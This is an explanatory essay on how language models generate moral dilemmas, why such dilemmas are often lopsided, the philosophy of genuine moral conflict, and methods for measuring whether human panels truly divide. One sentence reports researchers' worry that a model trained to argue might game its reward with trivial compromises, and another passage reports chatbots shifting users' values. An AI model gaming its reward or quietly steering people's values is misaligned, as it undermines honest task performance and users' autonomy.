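# Why safety-tuned language models write lopsided moral dilemmas, and how to get ones that divide thoughtful people

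## How language models come to write moral dilemmas

In psychologists' and philosophers' experiments, a moral dilemma is a short story that ends with someone forced to choose between two actions, each of which sacrifices something that matters morally. The best-known case is the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. People's answers show how they weigh one value against another, such as honesty against loyalty. Researchers now put the same kind of question to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This research requires hundreds or thousands of stories, so researchers often have a language model write them too.

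A common complaint about moral dilemmas written by language models is that they are too easy, or lopsided, because one option is plainly more acceptable than the other. A common explanation is the training that makes chatbots helpful and harmless. Judging either claim requires knowing how a model turns a researcher's request into a finished story.

### From web text to an assistant

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, it processes an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web, and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Wrong predictions lead to small corrections in the network's numerical weights. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science, gives the example of "The study found that". A model might assign "participants" an 8% chance of coming next, "women"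 6%, "students" 3%, and smaller chances to thousands of other tokens. To write a whole story, the model repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one.

A model with no further training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, including instructions. If it is given the line "Write a moral dilemma about a nurse", it may well write another exercise, as if the line came from a worksheet.

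Developers fix this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on requests paired with good responses until it reliably answers a request. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, on roughly 13,000 responses that people had written for the purpose. Barolo notes that newer systems often train on millions of responses, some of them machine-written.

Those examples show the model what an answer looks like, but preference training teaches it which of two decent answers is better. In the usual version, people compare several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report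 from the French company Mistral on its small models, describes a variant in which the model writes two candidate answers to each request and a reward model ranks them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists judgments by language models among the common kinds of preference data, cheap to collect but liable to carry over the judging model's biases.

Safety training mostly uses the same methods to make a model harmless. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference-training datasets, lists harmlessness with helpfulness, honesty and style among the qualities that developers steer toward. A safety-tuned model is a language model trained further after pretraining to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Nearly every model that a researcher can reach through a chat window is safety-tuned. The model learns its raters' idea of a good answer. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*,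 points out that about 40 mostly English-speaking people supplied the judgments for InstructGPT, and that matching people's preferences does not establish that a model is truthful or safe.

Preference training changes a model's token probabilities, and the model uses those same probabilities whether someone asks for tax advice or a story about a nurse.

### The prompt and the draw

The researcher's contribution begins with the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts to write. Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used GPT-4, then the strongest model available to them, to build *DailyDilemmas*, one of the larger collections of machine-written dilemmas. They started from short descriptions of everyday actions in Social Chemistry, a dataset that draws on Reddit posts. For each action, they asked GPT-4 for three sentences: some background, a short explanation of why the situation is an ethical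 dilemma, and a question beginning with a word such as "Do" or "Should".

GPT-4 turned the seed "When you don't like a certain food, eating it" into a dilemma about a dinner guest who dislikes the dish that a friend has worked hard to cook. It turned "staying at a stable job" into one about an employee who learns that a pharmaceutical company is hiding a drug's harmful side effects. The model added the drug and the cover-up, and details like these determine how hard the choice is. Chiu and colleagues picked seeds on which they expected at least some disagreement, but people who differ over staying in a stable job may agree completely about the hidden side effects.

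Prompts also vary in how firmly they demand a hard case. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) asked GPT-4o for real-life scenarios in which someone "faces an ethically significant choice". That wording doesn't require two defensible options, so a scenario about returning a lost wallet would satisfy it. The prompt in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tells the model to "avoid an obviously correct answer". Three models from OpenAI and Anthropic wrote 600 dilemmas from that prompt, and the researchers kept 60.

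Other teams check the dilemmas after they are written. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), GPT-5 and a smaller model wrote scenarios in which two values conflict, and other models judged whether the conflict was real and the two sides were comparably defensible. Because the judges are also language models, people might not find the two sides comparable even when a scenario passes.

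The story a model writes depends partly on chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature T, the model raises each probability p to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In Barolo's example, "participants" is about 2.7 times as likely as "students". At a temperature of 0.5 it becomes about 7 times as likely, and at a temperature of 2 only 1.6 times. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt yields practically the same story each time.

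Chiu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, partly because higher settings sometimes produced text that broke their required format, so their variety had to come from the seeds. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, used GPT-4 at a temperature of 1 to write 555 moral-dilemma templates. Some newer models do not accept a temperature setting. Barolo notes this of GPT-5, and OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, lists the setting as unsupported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher who wants varied stories from such a model has to vary the prompt.

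Barolo also warns that this kind of text generation favors typical patterns and underrepresents edge cases. This is a minor problem for most writing tasks, but dilemmas that divide thoughtful people may be among those edge cases.

### Why researchers use machine-written dilemmas

Researchers still have models write the stories, largely because few groups could pay people to write so many. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 28 language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They noted that models answer faster and more cheaply than people, which makes much bigger surveys possible, but bigger surveys need more questions. The team wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, ten for each of ten moral rules such as "do not kill", and had an OpenAI model produce 2,000 similar ones. They kept 680 after removing duplicates and incoherent cases. Chiu and colleagues generated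 more than 50,000 dilemmas and kept 1,360, spread evenly over 17 topics.

Researchers also want to control what goes into a story. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between large collections from the web or crowdworkers, which are uneven in quality, and the careful vignettes of psychology experiments, which are few. The paper instead uses a template that varies three features of a story. The harm is either a means to the good result or a side effect of it, it is either avoidable or bound to happen anyway, and the main character either causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in the details. In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, but doing so would close a well-loved recreation space for a while. Each of the 50 scenarios comes in all eight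 combinations, for a total of 400 test items, so a researcher can change one moral feature and keep the other two fixed.

GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions at once, so the team generated each version separately and supervised that stage by hand.

Fresh stories are also better than famous ones for testing a model's judgment. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that classic cases such as the trolley problem probably appear in models' pretraining text, so a model may repeat a familiar answer instead of judging the case. Machine-written stories also spare real people's privacy. Chiu and colleagues mention the ethical risk of collecting sensitive moral worries from Reddit users who may not know how their posts will be used.

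These are good reasons, but they apply even if the dilemmas are easy. A model can generate ten thousand cheap, novel, controlled scenarios in which every reader picks the same option.

### What an easy dilemma measures

Easy questions help check whether a model has picked up ordinary morality and can follow the question. Scherrer and colleagues deliberately made half of their survey easy. In one scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road can either slow down or accelerate and hit them. Most of the 28 models favoured the sensible action in the easy scenarios, though some of the smallest did so less consistently.

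The ambiguous half of the survey revealed more about how models weigh competing values. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. On cases like this, four commercial models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. None of the four correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group of mostly open-source models. Clear-cut scenarios, such as whether a driver should brake for a pedestrian, would not have shown this split, because nearly all the capable models choose to brake.

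The trouble starts when a collection of supposedly hard dilemmas includes easy ones. Chiu and colleagues say their dilemmas have no definitive right answer. In one of their printed examples, a hungry tenant finds a roommate's pizza in the fridge and wonders whether to take a slice without asking. A panel seems unlikely to split evenly over that.

A subtler case is more typical of the complaint, because it has everything a dilemma seems to need:

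> A hospital pharmacist finds that a friend and colleague has been taking painkillers from the hospital's stock. The friend has already asked for treatment, the hospital has a no-punishment programme for staff in her position, and no patient was affected. Should the pharmacist report it?

This scenario nominally sets loyalty to a friend against a duty to the hospital and its patients, but it gives little reason to stay silent. The no-punishment programme protects the friend's job, and she has already asked for help, so a report wouldn't betray her by exposing her addiction before she is ready to face it. Because no patient was affected, silence is a little less alarming, but the friend also won't have to answer for an injury if she is reported. Even loyalty is a reason to report, since a report brings her closer to the treatment she wants. The only reason left for silence is to avoid an awkward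 conversation. No panel has voted on this scenario, but it is fairly safe to predict that hardly anyone would hesitate to report.

The no-punishment programme is a mitigating detail, an added fact that makes one option less morally objectionable. The friend's request for treatment is close to a built-in resolution, a fact that removes the conflict before the reader has to choose.

Suppose a researcher uses the story anyway. Chiu and colleagues score a model by counting the values on the side it chose and subtracting the values on the side it rejected. A model that answers "report" would gain a point for honesty and lose one for loyalty. But loyalty wasn't really a reason against reporting in this story, so the score would record a preference that the answer doesn't show. The same problem arises when people answer. Someone who would take great risks to shield a friend and someone who would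 turn a friend in without a second thought can both choose "report" because it is the obvious answer, so the item can't be used to distinguish them as intended.

Researchers reuse one another's dilemmas, so these faults can spread. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared models with people on twelve vignettes, including three from DailyDilemmas and three from Fränken and colleagues, with only light changes to some. Weak dilemmas can cause a different problem when they are used to train models. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model to argue about moral conflicts and worried that it would earn its reward by proposing a trivial compromise wherever the story left room for one. They took their conflicts from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no course of action could satisfy both duties.

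Safety training may help explain why a model asked for a dilemma writes the pharmacist's story this way. Scherrer and colleagues found that several of the models with firm preferences on ambiguous questions had gone through safety procedures such as training on human preferences, and they suspect that this training instilled the preferences. But their evidence concerns how models answer dilemmas, and a model that favors one side when answering may not favor it when writing. Calling a story lopsided also requires some idea of what a balanced one looks like, so we first need to settle what would have to be true of the pharmacist, her friend and the hospital for the choice between them to be a real conflict.

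## What makes a moral conflict genuine

Philosophers have a fairly precise account of what the pharmacist's story lacks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, someone faces a genuine moral dilemma when five things are true:

1. She ought to do A.
2. She ought to do B.
3. She can do A, and she can do B.
4. She cannot do both.
5. Neither requirement overrides the other.

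A defence attorney can face a genuine moral conflict when a client admits to her in private that he lied under oath. She has a duty to keep her clients' secrets and a duty to be candid with the court, which includes telling the judge about the lie. She can't fulfil both duties, and neither obviously outweighs the other.

The first two conditions require a moral duty on each side. In *Problems of the Self*, the philosopher Bernard Williams set aside clashes between a duty and a mere desire, such as an attorney's wish to keep a client who pays well. The pharmacist's story fails here because hardly any duty of silence remains to conflict with the duty to report.

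The third condition excludes cases in which one of the options is no longer available. If the judge has already heard about the lie from someone else, the attorney can no longer keep it secret.

Whether a story meets the fourth condition depends on its details. In Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, the Greek commander can lead his expedition to Troy only if he kills his own daughter. Williams points out that a commander's duty to his expedition and a father's duty not to kill his child conflict only because of Agamemnon's circumstances. A dilemma writer therefore has to supply facts that rule out every way of fulfilling both duties. Any gap leaves a third option, which satisfies both sides well enough to avoid the choice. Sometimes the third option is just to wait. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who borrows a weapon from a friend, who later goes mad and asks for it back. The man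 ought to return what he borrowed and ought to protect people from harm, but he can do both by waiting to return the weapon until the friend has recovered.

Plato's case fails the fifth condition too, because preventing serious harm matters more than returning property promptly. But preventing harm doesn't always come first. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that no fixed ranking of duties is credible, since an important promise can outweigh a mild harm. So we can't tell whether a story is balanced from a pair of value labels such as "honesty against loyalty".

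### Can two conflicting duties both hold?

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would allow no genuine dilemmas. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, defines them as situations in which the agent acts wrongly whatever she does, and blame or guilt is therefore appropriate. If the attorney is in one, she deserves blame whether she speaks or stays silent.

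The best-known argument that this is impossible combines a description of her situation with two general principles:

1. The attorney ought to keep the secret.
2. She ought to tell the judge.
3. She can't do both.
4. If someone ought to do something, she can do it.
5. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 imply that she ought to do both, while premises 3 and 4 imply that it is not the case that she ought to do both. These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise is false. Philosophers call premise 4 "'ought' implies 'can'" and premise 5 the agglomeration principle.

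Opponents of dilemmas reject premise 1 or premise 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Earl Conee among those who think the general principles are true simply because of what the concepts mean, so the attorney's two duties cannot both stand. Either one overrides the other or, if they are equally strong, her only real duty is to do one or the other. Alan Donagan held instead that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions. On such a view, the rule of confidentiality might really be "keep your clients' secrets unless they lie under oath", and the attorney never had conflicting duties. Donagan did allow for dilemmas that people bring on themselves, for example by making two promises they know they can't both keep.

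Williams gave up premise 5. He noted that Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both. Similarly, buying either of two houses can be prudent even if buying both would be ruinous. Williams admitted that such examples don't prove that "ought" works the same way, but he thought they showed that agglomeration isn't self-evident. He also thought that dropping it gives a more realistic picture of someone in a moral conflict, who thinks that she ought to do each thing but not that she ought to do both.

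Ruth Barcan Marcus answered the related charge that a moral code must be inconsistent if it produces dilemmas. She counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. Attorneys could be both discreet and candid in a world where clients never lie under oath, so those two rules are consistent. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who ought to save each of two patients equally in need of his attention but cannot save both. His moral code is consistent by Marcus's definition, but that doesn't help him decide what to do.

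Rejecting agglomeration is not enough by itself to save genuine dilemmas, because a second argument against them doesn't rely on it. Telling the judge means not keeping the secret. So if the attorney ought to tell the judge, it seems to follow that she ought not to keep the secret. But she also ought to keep it, so the same act is both required and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the better argument for opponents of dilemmas because its two principles are harder to deny. The first is that no act is both required and forbidden. The second is that if you ought to do something, you also ought to do whatever doing it brings about. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the second principle, and Williams found a similar inference less than logically compelling.

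### The regret that remains

Williams's case rests less on logic than on how people feel after they have chosen. He compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who decides that one of two conflicting beliefs is false no longer holds it. But a desire can persist after a choice, so someone who turns down one job for another may still wish she could have taken both. Williams thought that duties resemble desires in this respect. Even if Agamemnon is convinced that he acted for the best, he lies awake, in Williams's words, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty", since the duty he failed to fulfil still applied to him.

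Critics could reply that killing a child would distress anyone, whatever they believed about duty. Williams answered with the milder case of a man who breaks a promise for a good reason. The man may still regret breaking it, and he would have nothing to regret if he didn't think promises matter morally.

*Moral dilemmas* (Nair, 2015) summarises a more formal version of this argument. It holds that guilt is appropriate only if someone ought to have done otherwise, and that in some hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever the person does. It follows that whatever she does in those cases, she ought to have done otherwise, which makes them genuine dilemmas.

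Conee and another opponent of dilemmas, Terrance McConnell, objected that this argument is circular, because anyone who insists that Agamemnon should feel guilt has already decided that he did wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that he should feel terrible, but the appropriate feeling might be regret, which, unlike guilt, doesn't involve believing that one has done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she caused but rightly think that she did nothing wrong.

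Guilt is also an unreliable guide. The same entry describes a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled slides under the car. The driver couldn't have seen him coming and was not at fault, but most people would understand his guilt and find it odd if he felt none. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, argues that Williams's version of the argument needs a further step to explain why people should regret not acting on a reason that a better one has defeated.

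McConnell concluded in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978) that the usual reasons for believing in genuine dilemmas are insufficient. He seems to be right about regret, since people who believe in genuine dilemmas and people who don't can both explain why Agamemnon feels it.

Regret is more useful as a practical check on a story. A researcher can ask what the main character would still owe someone after making the best choice. If the attorney tells the judge, she owes her client at least an explanation, and he has some reason to feel betrayed. The pharmacist who reports her friend owes that friend very little. But an easy story can also pass this check. Ross described someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need. The promise-breaker plainly did the right thing, but he should still make it up to whoever he let down.

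Researchers don't have to settle whether dilemmas exist in the strictest sense. Both sides of that debate accept that duties conflict and that people sometimes can't tell which one should prevail. Defenders of dilemmas add that sometimes neither duty does. Both kinds of case show how people weigh honesty against loyalty, because people have to do the weighing themselves. For these researchers, a moral conflict is genuine when someone cannot meet both of two moral requirements and neither clearly overrides the other. The word "clearly" makes this definition looser than the philosophers', so a researcher can use the attorney's story without first proving that her two duties are equally strong.

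### What people mistake for a conflict

High stakes can make an easy decision look like a dilemma. Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant sees that the cooling system is failing. Thousands of lives depend on whether she shuts down the reactor, but the decision is easy because a shutdown would cost the company only a day's income.

Missing facts can make a choice agonising without creating a second duty. Suppose a doctor knows that her unconscious patient has swallowed one of two poisons, and that the antidote to each makes the other poison worse. Her only duty is to save him, and a blood test would show which antidote to give. If this were a genuine moral conflict, she would still be torn after reading the results.

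Other stories describe a temptation to do wrong. In his book *How Good People Make Tough Choices*, Rushworth Kidder separated "moral temptations", which set right against wrong, from "ethical dilemmas", which set right against right, as Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh explain in *Right vs. Right* (2024). An accountant who could pay off his gambling debts with a client's money faces a temptation. He may struggle with it for weeks, but he has no moral reason to take the money. The hungry tenant eyeing a roommate's pizza faces a smaller temptation of the same kind.

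Kidder sorted right-against-right choices into four types: truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, and justice against mercy. A teacher who catches a struggling student cheating, for example, may owe the rest of the class equal treatment and owe the student some leniency. The four types are a good place to look for conflicts, and Yuan and colleagues built a set of test dilemmas from them. But a story that fits one of the types can still be easy to decide, like the pharmacist's, which sets truth against loyalty.

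An action can also be clearly right but hard to carry out. A man has to take the car keys from his father, who has dementia and has twice driven onto the pavement. He may dread the conversation for days without doubting that he should have it.

Public controversy is the hardest of these to tell apart from genuine conflict, because it can produce an even vote. Suppose wedding guests are asked whether the couple may serve lamb. Those who believe that animals have a right to life see a serious wrong on one side and a pleasant meal on the other, while those who believe that animals have no such right see no moral problem. The guests could split evenly even though hardly any of them feels torn.

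### Sophie's choice and Sartre's student

Two famous cases show that moral conflict and disagreement are only loosely connected. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will die. If she refuses, both will die. This is one of the strongest candidates for a genuine dilemma, because Sophie has the same duty to each child, so neither duty can override the other.

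Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist reply that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other. Most people already take that view of a bystander who can rescue only one of two drowning strangers, and few would say he does wrong by saving only one. Some philosophers find the reply less convincing in Sophie's case, where every available action seems forbidden.

A vote on Sophie's choice would reveal little. If researchers asked which child she should save and gave no details about either, voters could only guess, and they would probably divide about evenly. If the story mentioned that one child was younger, most voters might choose that child, even though Sophie's situation would be just as terrible. If researchers asked instead whether she should choose at all, most people would presumably say yes, since refusing costs both lives. Even a reliable result wouldn't show how people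 rank two values, because Sophie is trying to protect a child either way.

Jean-Paul Sartre's example is better suited to a vote. He described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to avenge him by fighting the Germans, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. By staying, he would almost certainly help one person, whereas by joining the Free French forces he would serve a much larger cause but might make no difference to it.

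The two options here serve different values, but voters could still split for more than one reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people attribute the difficulty to uncertainty about the consequences. One voter may assume that a single extra soldier changes nothing, while another assumes that he will save lives, even if they agree completely about how much his mother's needs should count. A researcher can test for this by adding a fact, such as that the student is a trained radio operator and a unit urgently needs one. If voters still divide, their disagreement is more likely to be about the duties themselves.

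A moral conflict can therefore be genuine even when people agree on what to do. Sophie's conflict would remain even if everyone voted for the younger child. People may also agree because they share an outlook, which could explain why nearly all of a panel of war veterans might send Sartre's student to fight. A split doesn't prove that a conflict is genuine either, since people can disagree about the wedding lamb or the two poisons without facing two competing duties.

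Votes are still good evidence, because when one duty clearly overrides another, most attentive readers will choose the same side. For example, suppose a model writes 100 stories, 20 of them with a genuine conflict, and a panel splits on 15 of those 20 and on 8 of the other 80. A researcher who keeps only the 23 contested stories loses 5 genuine conflicts, but the share of genuine conflicts rises from 20% to about 65%. Asking voters whether the option they rejected also had a moral claim on the character should raise that share further. Most of the wedding guests would say no, but someone who wanted the attorney to tell the judge could still admit that she owed her client confidentiality.

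## How to tell whether people really split

Suppose 100 people read the attorney's story and 60 say she should tell the judge. To compare that result with hundreds of other stories, a researcher needs a single number for how evenly people divided. One simple choice is the balance score, 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who choose the first option. An even split scores 1 and a unanimous vote scores 0. A 75/25 split scores 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, and a 90/10 split scores 0.36.

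The formula comes from the chance that two randomly chosen voters disagree, which is 2p(1 − p). That chance is at most one half, so doubling it gives a score between 0 and 1. The score falls slowly near an even split, so the 60/40 vote on the attorney still scores 0.96.

Researchers need votes because they can't reliably guess what will divide people. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They counted a case as controversial if fewer than 75% of participants agreed, equivalent to a balance score above 0.75. For the first of their two studies, they designed three cases to be controversial, but only one was.

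### How many votes are enough

A small panel can give a misleading score. Suppose 12 of 20 raters say the attorney should tell the judge. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a share, contains every true share p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of raters. If the true share were 75%, the standard error would be 9.7 percentage points and the observed 60% would be about 1.5 standard errors away, so 75% is inside the interval. If the true share were 80%, the observed share would be 2.2 standard errors away, so 80% is outside.

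The full 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so 20 votes are too few to distinguish an even split from a 75/25 one, and the true balance score could be anything from 0.68 to 1. If 60 of 100 raters made the same choice, the interval would run from 50% to 69%, which rules out a 75/25 split. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many voters. At 100 votes each, 500 dilemmas need 50,000 judgements. Smaller panels would reduce that number, but a researcher who keeps the most even results from many small panels will keep some that came out even by luck.

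Small panels also make people look less divided than they are. On average, a panel of n voters gives a score (1 − 1/n) times the true one. If a population is evenly divided, panels of 20 average 0.95 and panels of five average 0.8, partly because five people can't split evenly. Multiplying the score by n/(n − 1) corrects the average but doesn't make any one panel's score less noisy.

### Four ways to get an even split

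A large panel could divide evenly over the attorney for different reasons. Half may be sure that she should tell the judge and half sure that she shouldn't. Or nearly all may be torn and lean only slightly. Voters may also have pictured different facts, with some thinking the client's lie could send an innocent person to prison and others thinking it makes no difference to the verdict. Or many may have clicked a button without reading. The vote is 50/50 each time, but only the first two cases reveal much about how people weigh the two duties.

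Confidence ratings help to show whether people on opposing sides hold their views firmly. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked crowds at live events in two countries to rate from 0 to 10 how acceptable a controversial action was, such as an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and how certain they were of their rating. Between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10, depending on the scenario, and people with extreme ratings were usually more certain than people in the middle. But 29.4% of those who chose exactly 5 put their certainty at 8 or higher, so a middling answer can be a firm opinion.

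Low confidence is harder to interpret because it can reflect either conflict or indifference, which Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 other people has strong reasons on both sides, while someone deciding whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag has hardly any reason to choose either. If both people have to pick one option, both might pick at random, and the researcher couldn't tell which of them was conflicted.

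Asking people to rate the acceptability of each option separately would show whether they are torn, indifferent or firmly on one side. Someone torn over the attorney's dilemma would give low ratings to both telling the judge and staying silent, since each breaks a serious duty. Someone who is indifferent would rate both as fine, and someone with a firm view would rate one as fine and the other as wrong.

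Another way is to let people decline to choose, as long as they can say why. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports a small study in which indecision didn't simply mean that people wanted to flip a coin. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) offered language models more specific answers, including "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models seldom used them, but the same answers would show why a human voter hesitated.

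Comprehension questions identify readers who misunderstood the story. For the attorney's story, a researcher could ask who told the lie and whether the judge already knows about it. These questions won't identify people who read carefully but made different assumptions about details the story leaves out, so it also helps to ask about those assumptions, for example whether they thought the lie would change the verdict.

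Random clicking makes a lopsided vote look more even. In a larger kidney study, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 183 of 1,410 participants, about 13%, failed at least one attention check. If 13% of a panel clicked at random on a story that divides attentive readers 90/10, the vote would come out at about 85/15, and the balance score would rise from 0.36 to 0.52. Boerstler and colleagues caught careless participants with impossible cases, such as a patient who would lose ten years of life by receiving the kidney.

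Asking people the same question repeatedly also exposes carelessness and shows whether attentive voters have a settled view. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues showed people the same cases up to 20 times over two weeks, shuffling the layout each time. One case split the choices 52.9% to 47.1%, a balance score of almost 1. But the average participant gave their more common answer 86.4% of the time. Coin tosses would give about 60% rather than 50%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. So most of this split came from people who leaned consistently in different directions, although a few switched about as often as if they were tossing a coin.

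The same participants were at least 99% consistent, on average, on the three clear cases in that study, where careless participants would have switched too. They weren't rushing when they switched, either. On the most evenly split case, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took 13.7 seconds on average, and answers that matched it took 9.1. People also switched more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally.

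A changed answer can also be a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Some had apparently simplified their reasoning by the end, considering fewer facts about each patient. Others changed their answers in no clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive.

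### Asking people to think before they vote

The method so far only requires voters to pay attention. To test whether a dilemma divides thoughtful people, the researcher also has to give voters some reason to think about it.

The easiest way to tell whether people really split is to ask for written reasons, which also show when someone has misread the facts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in the city their partner likes. Participants had to write at least 30 words and couldn't paste text in.

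A researcher could also have voters read the best case for the side they rejected before they confirm their choice, but whoever writes the two cases can tip the vote by arguing one better. Letting a chatbot guide the reflection is less obviously risky, but it may shift the values people bring to the decision. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 150 of the participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with those who read the summary, those who chatted shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point values questionnaire, toward personal values such as achievement and away from social ones. The difference had nearly vanished by the next task. The researchers didn't record which option people recommended,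 so the study doesn't show that a chat changes votes, but fixed texts for both sides seem safer.

The most demanding test of thoughtfulness is to have people discuss the case and then vote again. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) gave 119 Japanese students the standard trolley problem and asked for a judgement within five seconds. 52.9% said they should pull the lever. That share fell to 43.7% when the students answered again with no time limit, and to 37.0% after about five minutes of discussion in groups of three or four. Reflection and discussion may have changed which side was ahead, but the students remained divided, with the balance score falling only from nearly 1 to 0.93. The study had no comparison group that answered three times without discussion, so it can't show how much of the change came from the discussion.

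Students who were reluctant to be responsible for a death were less likely to pull the lever, but concern for the one person's dignity and rights did not consistently have this effect. Some students may therefore have voted against pulling it because inaction felt less like a choice, rather than because they believed in a duty not to kill. A dilemma writer can reduce this problem by making both options actions, as the kidney cases do.

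Navajas and colleagues studied discussion on a larger scale, with 3,288 people in one experiment and 582 in another. People rated each action alone, discussed it in threes for up to two minutes, and then rated it again privately. The group's average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%, so talking didn't reliably pull people toward the middle. The two members who started furthest apart moved toward each other's views if their group had agreed on a shared rating, but otherwise neither had any detectable influence on the other. Groups were more likely to agree when the member in the middle was confident.

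Other groups have converged more clearly. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* reports that group members' private ratings varied less after deliberation than before. But people may converge because they heard a good argument or because they didn't want to stand out. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes an experiment by Kundu and Cummins in which people judged moral dilemmas among the researchers' accomplices and shifted their answers toward those the accomplices gave.

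A split that survives discussion is therefore better evidence of a hard case than a split on first reading. A split that disappears is ambiguous, so a researcher should collect private votes before and after the discussion and ask anyone who switched why. The researcher should give the second vote more weight if people switched because they hadn't thought about the innocent defendant, but not if they switched because everyone else seemed sure.

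### The same dilemma with a different panel

A balance score depends on the readers as well as the story. Hashimoto and colleagues' students, all female Japanese undergraduates with five seconds to answer, divided almost evenly on the trolley problem at first. In *Empathy for others' suffering and its mediators in mental health professionals*, 81.9% of participants said they would flip the switch, which gives a balance score of 0.59, and 13.9% said they would push a man to his death to save the five. The difference between the two groups on the switch case could come from culture, age, sex, time pressure or wording. A researcher who used the first panel would keep that case as evenly contested, while one who used the second might drop it.

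The effect of discussion also depends on participants' age. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* found that 21.5% of adults chose to act in the trolley problem when alone but agreed in a group to do nothing, compared with 6.4% of adolescents.

An even vote can also come from two groups that each agree among themselves. Suppose 50 defence attorneys all say that the client's secret comes first, and 50 judges all say that candour does. The combined balance score is 1, but the score within each profession is 0. The disagreement is real, but it reveals more about professional roles than about how hard any individual finds the choice. Reporting the score for each group as well as for the whole panel would show this.

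### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Few collections of dilemmas come with enough human votes to measure a split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) presents one that does, the Moral Dilemma Dataset. It draws on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024 and 51,776 judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgement consists of a verdict and the commenter's reasons for it.

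Language models have probably seen many of these posts in training, and they tend to side with the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's usual framing. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and kept the 7.2% it never flagged. To check that the retellings preserved the story, they gave 100 people multiple-choice questions about details such as who the narrator was and what action was in dispute. Depending on the question, 86% to 92% of those who read the retellings chose the most common answer among readers of the originals.

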